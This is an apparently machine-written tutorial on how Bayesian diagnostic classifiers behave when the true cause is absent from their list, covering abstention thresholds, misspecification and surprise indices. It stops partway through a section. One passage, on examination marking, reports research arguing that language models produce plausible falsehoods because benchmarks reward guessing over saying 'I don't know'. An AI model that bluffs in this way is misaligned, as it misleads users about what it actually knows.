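# When the true cause is not on the list: abstaining, and asking for evidence that could show the causal model is wrong

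## Why can a classifier be confident when the true cause is not on its list?

Diagnosis means reasoning back from effects to a cause. Doctors diagnose from symptoms and mechanics from engine noise, and computer programs now do it in both fields and many others. A common statistical design for these programs uses a causal model, which lists the possible causes and gives the probability of each cause and the probability that it would produce each finding. Given the findings of a case, the program computes how probable each listed cause is and reports the most probable one. A program that sorts cases into a fixed set of labels like this is called a classifier.

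A classifier picks from a list of causes that somebody wrote, and the true cause in a given case may be missing from it. The classifier could still name the listed cause that fits best. It could abstain, which means declining to name a cause and accepting the consequences. Or it could ask for more evidence that might show the list is inadequate. Choosing among these options is harder because a classifier's confidence often doesn't fall when the true cause is missing, and sometimes rises.

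### A sore throat with two listed causes

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a program diagnoses sore throats with a model that lists two causes, a cold and strep throat, which is a bacterial infection. Their prior probabilities, meaning their probabilities before any findings, are 80% for a cold and 20% for strep. A cold produces fever in 10% of cases and swollen neck glands in 10%, while strep produces each in 60%. The model also covers two laboratory tests for the bacterium, a rapid swab and a culture. Each is negative in 95% of colds and 5% of strep infections. To keep the arithmetic short, the example assumes that the findings are independent of one another once the cause is fixed.

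A patient arrives with glandular fever, a viral infection that the model has no way to name. For this program it is an unlisted cause. She has a fever and swollen glands. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities, multiplies each prior by the probability that the cause gives to the findings, then divides by the total:

$$P(c_i \mid e) = \frac{P(c_i)\,P(e \mid c_i)}{\sum_j P(c_j)\,P(e \mid c_j)}$$

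Here $c_i$ is a listed cause, $e$ is the findings, and the left-hand side is the posterior probability of the cause. The product is 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.008 for a cold and 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.072 for strep throat, so the probability of strep throat is 90%. When the swab comes back negative, the probability of a cold rises from 10% to 68%, and when the culture is also negative, it rises to 98%.

Neither test found any sign of a cold. Both counted against strep throat, and because the posteriors over the list must sum to one, the probability of a cold rose by the same amount that the probability of strep throat fell. Fever and swollen glands still occur together in only one cold in a hundred. Forced classification requires the program to choose one listed cause in every case, so it answers "a cold" and prints 98% beside it.

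Whether the 98% is a mistake depends on what it means. Stated probabilities are usually judged by calibration, their agreement with observed frequencies: of all the cases in which a program states 98%, about 98% should turn out as stated. Bayes' rule meets this standard if the program's assumptions match the conditions that produce the cases. *Long-Branch Attraction Bias and Inconsistency in Bayesian Phylogenetics*, a paper on reconstructing evolutionary trees, describes simulations in which the average posterior probability accurately predicted the share of correct answers, provided that the priors precisely matched the conditions behind the simulated data. Likewise, 98% is the right figure for patients if colds and strep infections are the only causes of a sore throat. That assumption fails for the woman, whose sore throat is caused by glandular fever.

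A calibration test on simulated patients would not reveal the problem either, because the model generates those patients. *Posterior simulation-based calibration tests of phylogenetic dating methods* gives a real example from an analysis that dated the branches of the horsefly family tree. Nearly all the estimates passed such a test, but comparing the fitted trees with those the model would predict showed that the model of tree growth did not match the data.

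### Three reasons for doubt

A program's answer may be uncertain because two listed causes fit the findings equally well (aleatoric uncertainty), because the program has seen too little data to estimate its parameters reliably (estimation uncertainty), or because no listed cause is right (model uncertainty). *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know* (Ruggieri and Pugnana, 2025) uses these names and surveys methods for handling each type.

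If the listed causes, say a cold and strep throat, give the findings the same probability, that probability cancels out of Bayes' rule and the posterior equals the prior. The program can then assign a high probability to one cause only if the prior already did.

Uncertainty from having little data also has to appear in the posterior, but in a different part of it. Suppose the designer took the 60% rate of swollen glands from ten strep patients, six of whom had them. A fully Bayesian program keeps a probability distribution over the unknown rate as well as the one over causes. If the distribution over the rate starts flat, its standard deviation is about 0.14 after ten patients and about 0.015 after a thousand, 600 of whom had swollen glands. A designer who plugs in 60% and discards the distribution hides this uncertainty, but that is a programming shortcut rather than a limit of the method.

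The posterior does not reliably become less certain when the true cause is missing from the list. If the patient's findings were a thousand times less probable under both listed causes, the top and bottom of the fraction in Bayes' rule would shrink by the same factor, and the posterior would stay the same. Bayes' rule only compares the listed causes with one another, so the posterior does not show how well even the best of them fits the findings. If an unlisted cause happens to produce findings that fit two listed causes equally badly, the posterior will look uncertain, but only by chance. Adding a catch-all entry for "some other cause" would allow probability to shift to it when the listed causes fit badly, but someone would have to state which findings "some other cause" predicts.

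Research on classifiers that can abstain has mostly studied two kinds of abstention. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) starts from the fact that a learned model always returns a prediction, however poor, and distinguishes two reasons to reject one. In diagnostic terms, a classifier may abstain because several listed causes fit (ambiguity rejection) or because the case is unlike anything the model covers (novelty rejection). Both kinds require a score and a threshold for that score.

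Both checks can miss the patient with glandular fever. Her case isn't ambiguous, because the classifier gives one diagnosis a probability of 98%. A novelty check measures how far a case is from the training examples, and hers may not be far from them. Under the model, about 7 in 1,000 patients have her findings, so a few thousand old records would include plenty of patients with the same combination.

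The two surveys also disagree on where a fault in the model belongs. Hendrickx and colleagues place it under ambiguity rejection. The true relation between findings and labels may lie outside the set of functions the program can learn, and they point out that more data will not fix this. Ruggieri and Pugnana connect ambiguity with randomness and novelty with estimation. For model uncertainty they turn to dynamic model selection, which picks the most competent of several existing models for each case. This helps with a disease missing from one model's list only if another of the models includes it.

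Statisticians have terms for whether the true model is on the list. *Bayesian Aggregation* (Yao, 2019) describes three situations, following Bernardo and Smith (1994), where M stands for the list of models. In an M-closed problem, one of the listed models generates the data, although nobody knows which. In an M-complete problem, the true model exists but is not on the list, and people use the list anyway because it is easier to compute with or explain. In an M-open problem, the true model is not on the list and nobody can write it down, because they lack the concepts, time or expertise. A designer who knows about glandular fever but omits it to keep the program small has an M-complete problem. A doctor in the first weeks of an unknown epidemic has an M-open one, although the program itself has no way to distinguish the two cases.

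The last two are not sharply separated. *Frequentist Oracle Properties of Bayesian Stacking Estimators* (2024) reserves "M-open" for processes that nobody can conceptualise, which is stricter than Yao's usage. *Online Prediction For Streaming Observational Data* (2025) states that the term has no precise definition and that two people may reasonably disagree about the same dataset. There is less room for disagreement about the M-closed assumption, which Yao sees little reason to believe outside rare settings such as computer simulations, where someone wrote the true process and can check.

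### How a causal model can be wrong

A model is misspecified when no setting of its parameters reproduces the process that generates the data (Tang, Sloman and Kaski, 2026, *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, give a formal definition). Almost every model is misspecified in this sense. *Testing adequacy for DNA substitution models* makes this point about its own field, where the most one can hope for is that inference stays valid when the misspecification is not severe. So misspecification alone is a poor reason to abstain. The concern for a diagnosis is model inadequacy, which is misspecification serious enough to make the diagnosis or the decision wrong.

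A missing cause is the most obvious way for a model to be inadequate, but there are others. A known variable may lack a state. Some people carry the streptococcus bacterium without being ill from it, and a model that has only the states "infected" and "free of it" will misdiagnose a carrier who has a cold. A causal link may also be wrong or absent. Paracetamol lowers a fever, so if the model has no link from the drug to temperature, a treated patient's normal temperature will count as evidence against strep throat when it should have very little weight.

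A background condition may also fail. The test rates in the example hold for patients who have taken no antibiotics, so someone who took some last night can have strep throat and a negative culture. Finally, the data may be faulty, as when a laboratory swaps two swabs. The program can then give a wrong answer even if the true cause is on the list and every probability in the model is correct.

General statistical accounts of misspecification list many of the same reasons a model can be wrong. Tang and colleagues name omitted variables, mistaken assumptions about the error structure and too narrow a class of models. Barlas, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference*, add outliers from faulty equipment and poor data collection. They also note that scientists often leave things out on purpose to keep a model simple enough to use.

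### A coin whose true bias is missing

The throat example used invented rates, which a sceptical reader might doubt. A coin is a simpler example. Suppose a classifier lists two kinds of bent coin, one that lands heads with probability 0.3 and one with probability 0.8, and gives them equal priors. The coin being tossed is actually fair, and 100 tosses produce 50 heads.

For any particular sequence with 50 heads and 50 tails, the first hypothesis gives a probability of 0.3⁵⁰ × 0.7⁵⁰, or 0.21⁵⁰. The second gives 0.8⁵⁰ × 0.2⁵⁰, or 0.16⁵⁰. With equal priors the posterior odds are the ratio of the two:

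$$\left(\frac{0.21}{0.16}\right)^{50} = 1.3125^{50} \approx 800{,}000$$

The classifier reports a bias of 0.3 with a posterior of about 0.999999.

A coin with bias 0.3 should give about 30 heads in 100 tosses, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.3 × 0.7), or 4.6. Fifty heads is more than four standard deviations above that. The binomial probability of 50 or more heads is 0.000022, roughly 1 in 45,000. So a result this high would almost never occur under the hypothesis that leads by 800,000 to 1. That hypothesis leads because its only rival fits much worse. A coin with bias 0.8 would give 50 heads or fewer about twice in a hundred billion runs. A fair coin, which isn't on the list, gives 50 or more heads in 54% of runs.

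Chance could also have reversed the verdict. If the same coin had landed heads 60 times, the odds would have been about 6,000 to 1 in favour of 0.8. A fair coin lands heads at least 60 times in about 3% of such runs.

### Convergence to the nearest wrong hypothesis

More tosses would not bring the classifier to its senses. To see why, one needs a measure of how far a hypothesis $f$ lies from the true distribution $g$, and the relevant one is the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

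$$D(g \,\|\, f) = \sum_x g(x)\,\log\frac{g(x)}{f(x)}$$

The divergence of a hypothesis from the truth is the average logarithm of how much more probable the truth makes each outcome $x$ than the hypothesis does, with outcomes weighted by how often they really occur. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, the fair coin has a divergence of 0.087 from the 0.3 hypothesis and 0.223 from the 0.8 hypothesis. The logarithm of the odds in favor of 0.3 therefore grows by the difference, 0.136, with each toss on average. Over 100 tosses it grows by 13.6, and $e^{13.6}$ is again about 800,000. At this rate the odds double about every five tosses, and they keep doubling as long as the tosses continue.

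The "nearest" candidate in this sense may not be the one with the smallest numerical difference. A coin with a true bias of 0.555 is slightly closer to 0.8 than to 0.3 by subtraction, but in the long run the posterior concentrates on 0.3.

The coin example illustrates a general result. *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) proved that, under certain conditions, the posterior concentrates on a limited set of hypotheses as data accumulate, even when none of the hypotheses is true. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) extended the theory to very large models and showed that the posterior concentrates near the hypothesis with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth.

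Kleijn and van der Vaart's theorem requires the observations to be independent draws from one fixed distribution. The smallest divergence must be finite, so the nearest hypothesis cannot give probability zero to anything that happens. The prior must put enough weight close to that hypothesis, and the model must not be too complex, as measured by the number of sets needed to cover it. Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, show by examples that the usual assumption about the prior's support is not enough by itself. For a short list of fully specified causes, most of these conditions are unnecessary, and the result follows from the law of large numbers.

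Independence is the condition most likely to fail in diagnosis, because a doctor chooses each test based on earlier results. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) studies learners who choose their actions this way. The hypothesis nearest the truth then depends on the mix of actions taken, and Berk's result does not establish whether the learner's behaviour ever stabilises. A program whose list omits the true disease might therefore settle on different wrong diseases under different testing habits.

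Choosing the nearest hypothesis is sometimes harmless. Kleijn and van der Vaart give the example of fitting a curve on the assumption that measurement errors follow the normal, bell-shaped distribution. The model is misspecified if the errors follow some other distribution, but it can still recover the right curve. Choosing the nearest hypothesis is riskier in diagnosis, because the nearest listed disease may need quite different treatment from the real one.

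Yao points out that with unlimited data the nearest model gets all the weight, however close the others are. If two hypotheses tie for nearest, the posterior may never settle on either one or on a fixed split between them, as in an example Berk gave.

### Equally wrong trees

Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, analysed such ties and near-ties. Their simplest case is also a fair coin, with listed biases of 0.4 and 0.6. Both hypotheses are wrong by exactly the same amount, so the data give no reason to prefer either. Yet in large samples the posterior probability of each is almost never near one half. With 1,000 tosses it falls between 1% and 99% in only 27% of datasets, and with a million tosses in fewer than 1%. In the limit, the classifier is certain of 0.4 in half of datasets and of 0.6 in the other half.

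If one wrong hypothesis is slightly closer to the truth than the other, it can still take many observations for the posterior to favour it reliably. When Yang and Zhu changed the 0.4 hypothesis to 0.42, making it closer to the truth than 0.6, the 0.6 hypothesis still received a posterior above 99% in 14.8% of datasets of 1,000 tosses. The polarised behaviour appears whenever the tied hypotheses are wrong and make different predictions at their best-fitting settings, even if they have free parameters.

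The motivating problem came from phylogenetics, the reconstruction of evolutionary trees from DNA. Bayesian methods in that field give posterior probabilities of 100% so often that biologists commonly report only the lower ones. The first such calculation, for five species of great apes, gave one tree a posterior probability of 0.9999 from just 739 DNA positions. Some of these high probabilities must be spurious, because different evolutionary models applied to the same data can support conflicting trees.

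Yang and Zhu simulated DNA for four species that had all split from a single point (a "star tree"), with some positions evolving faster than others. They then compared three branching trees using a model that assumes one rate for every position. All three trees were equally wrong. Yang and Zhu predicted from theory that each large dataset would give one tree nearly all the probability, and that each tree would be favored in a third of the datasets. The simulation results matched this prediction.

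The second simulation is closer to ordinary practice because the true tree was on the list. That tree had a very short internal branch, and the only error was assuming a single rate. Yang and Zhu generated 1,000 datasets at each of several lengths.

| DNA positions | True tree received under 1% | A wrong tree received over 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8.3% of datasets | 3.8% of datasets |
| 10,000 | 25.0% | 16.6% |
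| 100,000 | 10.2% | 9.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 0% | 0% |

Increasing the number of positions from 1,000 to 10,000 made confident errors about four times as frequent. The method eventually favored the true tree because that tree was the least wrong of the three, but Yang and Zhu describe the method as becoming overconfident before it becomes reliable. This is a concern for diagnosis because every candidate answer was on the list, and a fault elsewhere in the model was still enough to corrupt their ranking.

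Yang and Zhu suggest only that this may be a major factor in the suspicious figures in published trees. They also consider a rival explanation, that neighbouring positions in DNA depend on one another and so carry less information than the models assume. That should make the problem worse in protein-coding genes than in other DNA, but the evidence they cite suggests the opposite. A patient supplies far fewer findings than a genome, but a few are enough to make a classifier confident if each one separates the listed causes sharply, as the two negative throat tests did.

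Some defend the method by arguing that Bayes' rule correctly summarises the prior and the evidence, and that anyone who leaves the true model out of the comparison has made a "user error". Yang and Zhu discuss this defence and reply that extreme sensitivity to the assumed model is undesirable in any method of inference. Even people who know that the truth is not on the list must spread 100% of their prior probability over it, which *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) identifies as the main objection to averaging over an incomplete list. The defenders seem to be right about the mathematics, but a doctor who reads "98%, a cold" cannot tell from the number whether the true cause was left off the list.

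## How does an abstention threshold work, and what does it assume?

The standard rule for when a program should abstain comes from early work on machines that read characters. In *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions*, Chow (1957) assigned weights to errors, rejections and correct readings, and looked for the policy with the lowest expected loss. In the simplest version, the loss is 0 for a correct answer, 1 for an error, and $c$ for abstaining, where $c$ is between 0 and 1.

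Suppose the most probable listed cause has posterior probability $p$. Naming it leads to an error with probability $1-p$, so the expected cost of answering is $1-p$. Naming any other cause would cost more on average. Abstaining costs $c$ whatever the truth is. The program should therefore answer only when $1-p \le c$, which rearranges to Chow's rule:

$$p \ge 1 - c$$

With $c = 0.1$, one wrong diagnosis is as bad as ten abstentions, and the program answers only if its most likely diagnosis has a probability of at least 90%. Highleyman (1962), who credits the general solution to Chow, gives errors and abstentions separate penalties. Only the ratio of the two affects the threshold, so if a misdiagnosis costs £500 and a referral £50, $c$ is again 0.1.

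When some errors are worse than others, the program has to compare $c$ with the expected loss of its best answer. Suppose calling strep throat a cold has a loss of 5 instead of 1. If the program is 95% sure of a cold and gives strep the other 5%, answering "cold" has an expected loss of 0.05 × 5 = 0.25. This is more than $c$, so the program should abstain, even though 95% is above the ordinary threshold.

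After the negative swab, the program gives the woman with glandular fever a 68% probability of having a cold. Answering would have an expected loss of 0.32, so it rightly abstains. The negative culture then raises the probability to 98%, and the program goes from a correct abstention to a wrong answer, "a cold". Chow took the character style and noise statistics as given and adequate, but the model's probabilities for this woman are inadequate.

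The rule can also go wrong when the list is complete. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the posterior probabilities contain estimation errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. For instance, if a program regularly overestimates the probability of strep throat, the designer can require 95% for strep and keep 90% for colds. This helps with errors specific to the listed diagnoses, but not with an unlisted one such as glandular fever, which has no threshold to adjust.

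### The trade-off between coverage and errors

Chow's rule needs a price for abstaining, which a hospital may be unable to state. It may find it easier to say how many errors it can tolerate. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, describe abstention as a trade between two quantities. Coverage is the share of cases that the program answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. If $g(x)$ is 1 when the program answers case $x$ and 0 when it abstains, and $\ell(x)$ is 1 when its preferred answer is wrong and 0 otherwise, then

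$$\text{coverage} = E[g(x)], \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{E[\ell(x)\,g(x)]}{E[g(x)]}$$

Each threshold gives one risk value and one coverage value, and plotting these pairs for all thresholds gives the risk-coverage curve. The sore-throat model is small enough to work out by hand. The figures below assume that colds and strep infections really are the only causes, and that every patient has had the swab but not the culture.

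| Program answers when $p$ is at least | Coverage | Selective risk | Average cost if $c = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| any value | 100% | 4.8% | 0.048 |
| 0.90 | 92.6% | 1.5% | 0.021 |
| 0.95 | 82.8% | 0.8% | 0.024 |
| 0.99 | 68.6% | 0.3% | 0.033 |

The loss is lowest at a threshold of 0.90, as Chow's rule predicts. Higher thresholds still reduce the error rate, but each additional error avoided takes more than ten additional abstentions.

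A hospital that prefers to limit errors can choose the highest coverage whose selective risk stays below a target. With a target of 1%, it would pick the 0.95 row. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) studies this version alongside Chow's.

### Setting the threshold on past cases

The table came from the model alone, without any patient's true diagnosis. That is valid only if the model is right, so designers usually set the threshold on held-out data, which are cases with known answers that they kept out of training. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) describes a method in which the user chooses an acceptable risk and the classifier rejects as many cases as needed to stay within it with high probability.

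The qualifier "with high probability" is needed because a threshold can do well on a finite set of records by chance. Suppose the target is a 2% error rate and the designer wants 95% confidence of meeting it. If the true error rate among answered cases were 2%, 149 correct answers in a row would occur slightly less than 5% of the time, since 0.98¹⁴⁹ is about 0.049. So 149 answered cases without an error are enough to support the claim, and more are needed if there are any errors. A designer who tries many thresholds on the same records also has to use a stricter test for each, because otherwise one may pass by chance.

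This guarantee doesn't require the causal model to be correct. If the held-out records include patients with glandular fever, the program's answers for them count as errors, and the method must raise the threshold or report that no threshold meets the target. But the records must contain the true diagnosis. If a clinic's forms offered only "cold" and "strep", staff would have recorded those patients under one or the other, and some of the program's errors would count as correct.

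The new cases must also resemble the old ones. *Agnostic Pointwise-Competitive Selective Classification* makes the usual assumption that examples are drawn independently from one unknown distribution, and it defines coverage and risk as averages over that distribution. Suppose a program errs on 1.5% of the cases it answers. If patients from an outbreak of glandular fever then make up 5% of those cases, and the program misdiagnoses all of them, its error rate rises to 0.95 × 1.5% + 5%, or about 6.4%. The guarantee doesn't cover those patients, and keeping a guarantee when the distribution changes requires other methods.

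A stronger kind of guarantee assumes that the list of candidate rules includes the correct one, instead of assuming a fixed distribution. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (Balsubramani, 2015) reviews the "knows what it knows" model of learning, in which a program may abstain but, in the basic version, must never be wrong. The simplest method starts with a finite set of candidate rules. The program answers when all the remaining rules agree. When they disagree, it abstains, learns the correct answer and discards every rule that got the case wrong. Each abstention removes at least one rule, so a program with a million rules abstains at most 999,999 times and makes no errors, even if an adversary picks the cases.

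Allowing a few mistakes makes this far more practical. Balsubramani describes an extension that allows up to $k$ mistakes and needs at most $(k+1)|\mathcal{H}|^{1/(k+1)}$ abstentions, where $|\mathcal{H}|$ is the number of rules. For a million rules, the limit falls to 2,000 abstentions if one mistake is allowed and 300 if two are. All these limits assume that the true rule is among the candidates. If it isn't, the remaining rules can all agree on a wrong answer, and Balsubramani notes that requiring no mistakes then stops making sense.

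### The same rule in examinations

Examiners face Chow's problem when they decide how to mark a blank answer. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, so a guess can only help. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this marking helps explain why language models produce plausible falsehoods instead of admitting uncertainty. Developers tune the models to do well on such tests. Of the ten popular benchmarks in the paper's review, nine mark answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know".

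They propose stating a confidence target $t$ in the instructions. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. For someone whose answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected score is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive exactly when $p > t$. A target of 0.9 carries a penalty of 9 points, and a target of 0.75 carries 3 (the paper prints 2, but its own formula gives 3). Setting $t$ to 0 recovers ordinary marking. This is Chow's rule with $t = 1-c$. At $t = 0.9$, a wrong answer leaves the candidate ten points worse off than a correct one and a blank leaves them one point worse off, which is the ratio in the earlier example with $c = 0.1$.

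Ideally, the penalty might reflect the harm an error does, but Kalai and colleagues consider that impractical because the harm differs between applications and users. An arbitrary target is still useful if the instructions state it, since examiners can vary the target and check whether the model's abstentions change accordingly. *Nature* has since published *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), whose title contains the same criticism of accuracy as a measure.

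The penalty ties a program's score to how it acts on its confidence, but that confidence still has to be accurate. If a patient has an unlisted disease, a program that calculates a 98% probability of "a cold" from the two-cause model would still answer at a target of 0.9 and lose nine points. Repeated losses like this could reveal a problem, but only if the test includes patients with unlisted diseases and the answer key names those diseases correctly.

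### Abstaining for lack of data

Chow's rule treats a posterior of 50% the same way whether it rests on ten patients or ten thousand. Franc and Paplham (2025), in *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction*, propose abstaining only when the uncertainty comes from having too little data. Their measure is regret, the expected loss of the program's prediction minus the expected loss of the best possible prediction, which a program would make if it knew the true parameters. When every error costs 1, the regret for a case with findings $x$, given training data $D$, is

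$$E_{\theta}\!\left[\max_y P(y \mid x, \theta)\right] - \max_y P(y \mid x, D)$$

The first term averages the top probability over the parameter settings $\theta$ that are still consistent with the data. The second is the top probability after the program averages its predictions over those settings. The program abstains when the difference exceeds a chosen penalty $\delta$.

Two patients show how this differs from Chow's rule. For the first, thousands of records show that her findings occur equally often in colds and strep infections. Even a program that knew the true probabilities would be right only half the time, so the regret is zero and the program answers. The second patient has a rare combination of findings, and the data allow two equally plausible settings, one giving a cold a 90% probability and the other giving strep throat 90%. Averaging the two again gives each disease 50%, but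 a program that knew the correct setting would be right 90% of the time. The regret is therefore 0.4, and the program abstains if $\delta$ is below 0.4. Chow's rule with $c = 0.1$ would abstain for both patients.

A doctor diagnosing a patient cares about the chance of error, not how it compares with the lowest achievable chance, so answering when two diseases are equally likely would be odd. Regret seems more useful for deciding where to collect more training data.

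Franc and Paplham tested the idea on simulated data from cubic curves with added noise, varying the size of the training set and averaging over 3,000 trials. At every size, the new rule had the lowest regret over all coverage levels combined, although with small datasets it hardly differed from a Bayesian rule based on total uncertainty. They scored the rules on the same regret that the method minimises, and the simulation drew its curves from the prior and model family that the program assumed. The result therefore checks the derivation but doesn't show what happens when the model family is wrong, because both the simulation and the theory assume that the family contains the true distribution.

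The regret can be zero even when a cause is missing from the list. If the designer knows the rates for colds and strep infections exactly, only one parameter setting remains and the two terms in the formula are equal. The regret for the woman with glandular fever is then zero, so this rule would never abstain for her.

### Why recalibration barely changes the ranking

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compare a classifier's accuracy with that of an ideal version that ranks all its correct answers above all its wrong ones. The gap is the difference between the two accuracies at the same coverage, the share of cases answered. If a classifier is right on 80% of cases, the ideal version could answer 80% of cases without an error. At 90% coverage, its accuracy would be 0.8/0.9, or about 89%.

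They bound the gap by a sum of five terms. Some cases are unpredictable from their findings (Bayes noise), and the type of model may be too simple to express the best rule (approximation error). Confidence scores may rank wrong answers above right ones (ranking error). The fourth term is statistical noise from a finite sample, and the fifth covers imperfect training and changes in the distribution of cases. The terms interact, so the sum doesn't cleanly separate how much each source contributes to the gap. For example, a more capable model often reduces both approximation error and ranking error.

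Designers often respond to overconfidence by recalibrating the stated probabilities. Many methods pass them through an increasing function, which might turn 98%, 93% and 68% into 85%, 80% and 60%. The order is unchanged, so a program that answers the top third of cases still answers the same third. Recalibration can change which cases the program answers under Chow's rule, which compares $p$ with a fixed number. With a threshold of 90%, the program would answer the first two cases before recalibration and none afterward. But this only moves it to a different point on the same risk-coverage curve.

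Temperature scaling, the most common method for neural networks, is a partial exception. It divides the raw scores for all classes by one constant before converting them to probabilities. With three or more classes, this can reorder some cases, but the effect is small. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 categories, Rabanser and Papernot found that temperature scaling made three kinds of network much better calibrated but left the gap largely unchanged. Averaging the predictions of five separately trained networks narrowed the gap most, because it changed the ranking.

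Handling unlisted causes also requires changing how answers are ranked. The woman's "cold" gets 98%, while a man with a positive swab and only one of the two symptoms gets 93% for strep throat, probably correctly. Applying an increasing function to these scores can't rank her answer below his. Averaging several networks might not do so either if they all learned from the same two labels. Rabanser and Papernot leave the rejection of cases from outside the training distribution to future work, but they did test milder changes, including corrupted photographs and cancer slides from a different hospital. The gap widened as the corruption grew, and they write that classifiers become "over-confidently wrong" under such changes.

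### Groups for which abstention fails

Abstention can also fail to protect a group of patients without this showing in the average accuracy. Stanford AI Lab's account of *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, a 2021 paper by Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, includes the example of pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs that doctors often treat with a chest drain. A program trained on X-rays can learn to treat the drain as a sign of the disease. It then tends to miss the patients who still need treatment, those with the fluid but no drain yet.

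The researchers raised the confidence threshold on five datasets and tracked the accuracy of the remaining answers. Average accuracy rose reliably on all five. Accuracy for the worst-served group fell on a hair-colour task. On three other datasets, including the X-rays, it never rose by more than 10 points until the program was answering very few cases. On the fifth, a language task, it rose slowly but reached 80% only when the program was answering very few cases.

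Their theory explains the pattern by how accurate the program is on each group when it answers everything. For a broad class of confidence distributions, raising the threshold improves a group's accuracy if it starts at 50% or more and lowers it otherwise. When a misleading cue makes most answers in a group wrong, the confident answers are the ones that follow the cue most closely.

Patients with an unlisted disease are the extreme case, because the model's accuracy on them is zero at every threshold. Abstention can only reduce how many of them get a wrong answer. The remedy the researchers found most promising is to train the underlying model to perform similarly across groups before adding a threshold. This requires knowing the groups in advance and labelling every training example with its group, which is impossible for a disease nobody has thought of.

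### Correcting the threshold for doubt about the model

Chow's rule can take account of a missing cause if the designer puts a probability on it. Let $\varepsilon^*$ be the model-failure probability for a case, the probability that the model doesn't apply to it, given the findings. The posterior $p$ is the probability that the leading cause is right if the model does apply. If every listed answer is wrong when the model fails, the answer is correct with probability $(1-\varepsilon^*)p$, and the rule becomes

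$$(1-\varepsilon^*)\,p \ge 1-c \qquad\text{or}\qquad \varepsilon^* \le 1 - \frac{1-c}{p}$$

For $p = 0.97$ and $c = 0.1$, the limit is 1 − 0.9/0.97, or about 7.2%, so the program should abstain if more than about one in fourteen such patients has a cause that is not on the list. At $p = 0.93$ the limit is only 3.2%. Even at $p = 1$ it is 10%, which equals $c$, so once $\varepsilon^*$ is above $c$ the program should abstain however well the evidence separates the listed causes.

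The assumption that every listed answer is wrong is reasonable when the true disease is missing from the list, but it is too pessimistic for some other failures. If the laboratory swapped two swabs, for example, the program may still name the right illness by luck. If the answer is right with probability $r$ when the model fails, the limit becomes $(p - (1-c))/(p - r)$. With $r = 0.5$, it rises from 7.2% to about 15%.

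A designer who is unsure of $\varepsilon^*$ can use its average, because the expected loss from answering is linear in $\varepsilon^*$. For example, someone who thinks 2% and 20% are equally likely can use 11%, which is high enough to abstain at any value of $p$ when $c = 0.1$.

Using the same $\varepsilon^*$ for every patient is a more serious mistake. Multiplying every $p$ by the same $1-\varepsilon^*$ is another increasing function, so it only moves the threshold. A flat 5% raises the threshold from 90% to 94.7%. The program then abstains for the patient with the positive swab and one symptom, whose $p$ is 93%, but still gives the woman with glandular fever a diagnosis of a cold. Her $\varepsilon^*$ has to be higher than his, and only the poor fit between her findings and the listed causes can make it higher.

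## Can the findings in a single case show that no listed cause fits?

The denominator in Bayes' rule is the total probability of a patient's findings under the model, so it seems like a natural measure of how well those findings fit the model as a whole. For the woman with glandular fever, it is about 7 in 1,000.

A low probability proves little by itself, because any detailed set of findings is improbable. *An Approximation of Surprise Index as a Measure of Confidence* (Zagorecki, Kozniewski and Druzdzel, 2015) compares a model of five fair coin tosses with a model of twenty. Five heads in a row have a probability of about 3% and twenty heads about one in a million, yet both models describe the same mechanism correctly. Every other sequence of twenty tosses is just as improbable. A program that flagged every probability below 1% would therefore flag nearly every patient with a long record.

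*Conflict and Surprise* (Laskey, 2013; first appeared in 1991) concludes that "low" must mean low relative to the other findings that might have turned up.

### The surprise index

Habbema proposed a comparison of this kind in 1976. His surprise index is the total probability of all combinations of findings that are no more probable than the one observed. A small index means that, under the model, combinations this improbable should rarely occur.

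The sore-throat model has four yes-or-no findings and so 16 possible combinations. Six are less probable than the woman's, and in all six the patient has at least one symptom and the two laboratory tests disagree. Her surprise index is the total probability of those six combinations and her own, which is 3.8%. *Analysis in HUGIN of Data Conflict* (Jensen, Chamberlain and colleagues, 1990) reports that Habbema thought a threshold between 1% and 10% would be realistic. A 5% threshold would flag her case, but a 1% threshold would not.

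The treatment of ties can greatly change the index. Zagorecki and colleagues include only combinations that are strictly less probable than the observed one, so every sequence of fair coin tosses has an index of 0, the most surprising value possible, although nothing surprising has happened. If equally probable combinations are also included, as in the calculation above, every sequence has an index of 1.

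The larger problem is the amount of computation the index requires. Each extra yes-or-no finding doubles the number of combinations, so thirty findings give more than a billion. For large models, Zagorecki and colleagues suggest an approximation. The program draws random cases from the model, takes the logarithm of each case's probability, and fits a normal curve to the results. The estimated index is the share of the area under the curve that lies below the patient's value. They give a statistical reason to expect the logarithms to be roughly normally distributed when there are many variables, but report no figures on how accurate the estimates are.

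### An alarm with no vibration

Jensen and colleagues wanted something quick enough to compute for every case. They worked with Bayesian networks, causal models drawn as graphs, with arrows from causes to effects and a table of probabilities for each variable. HUGIN is a program for calculating with such networks.

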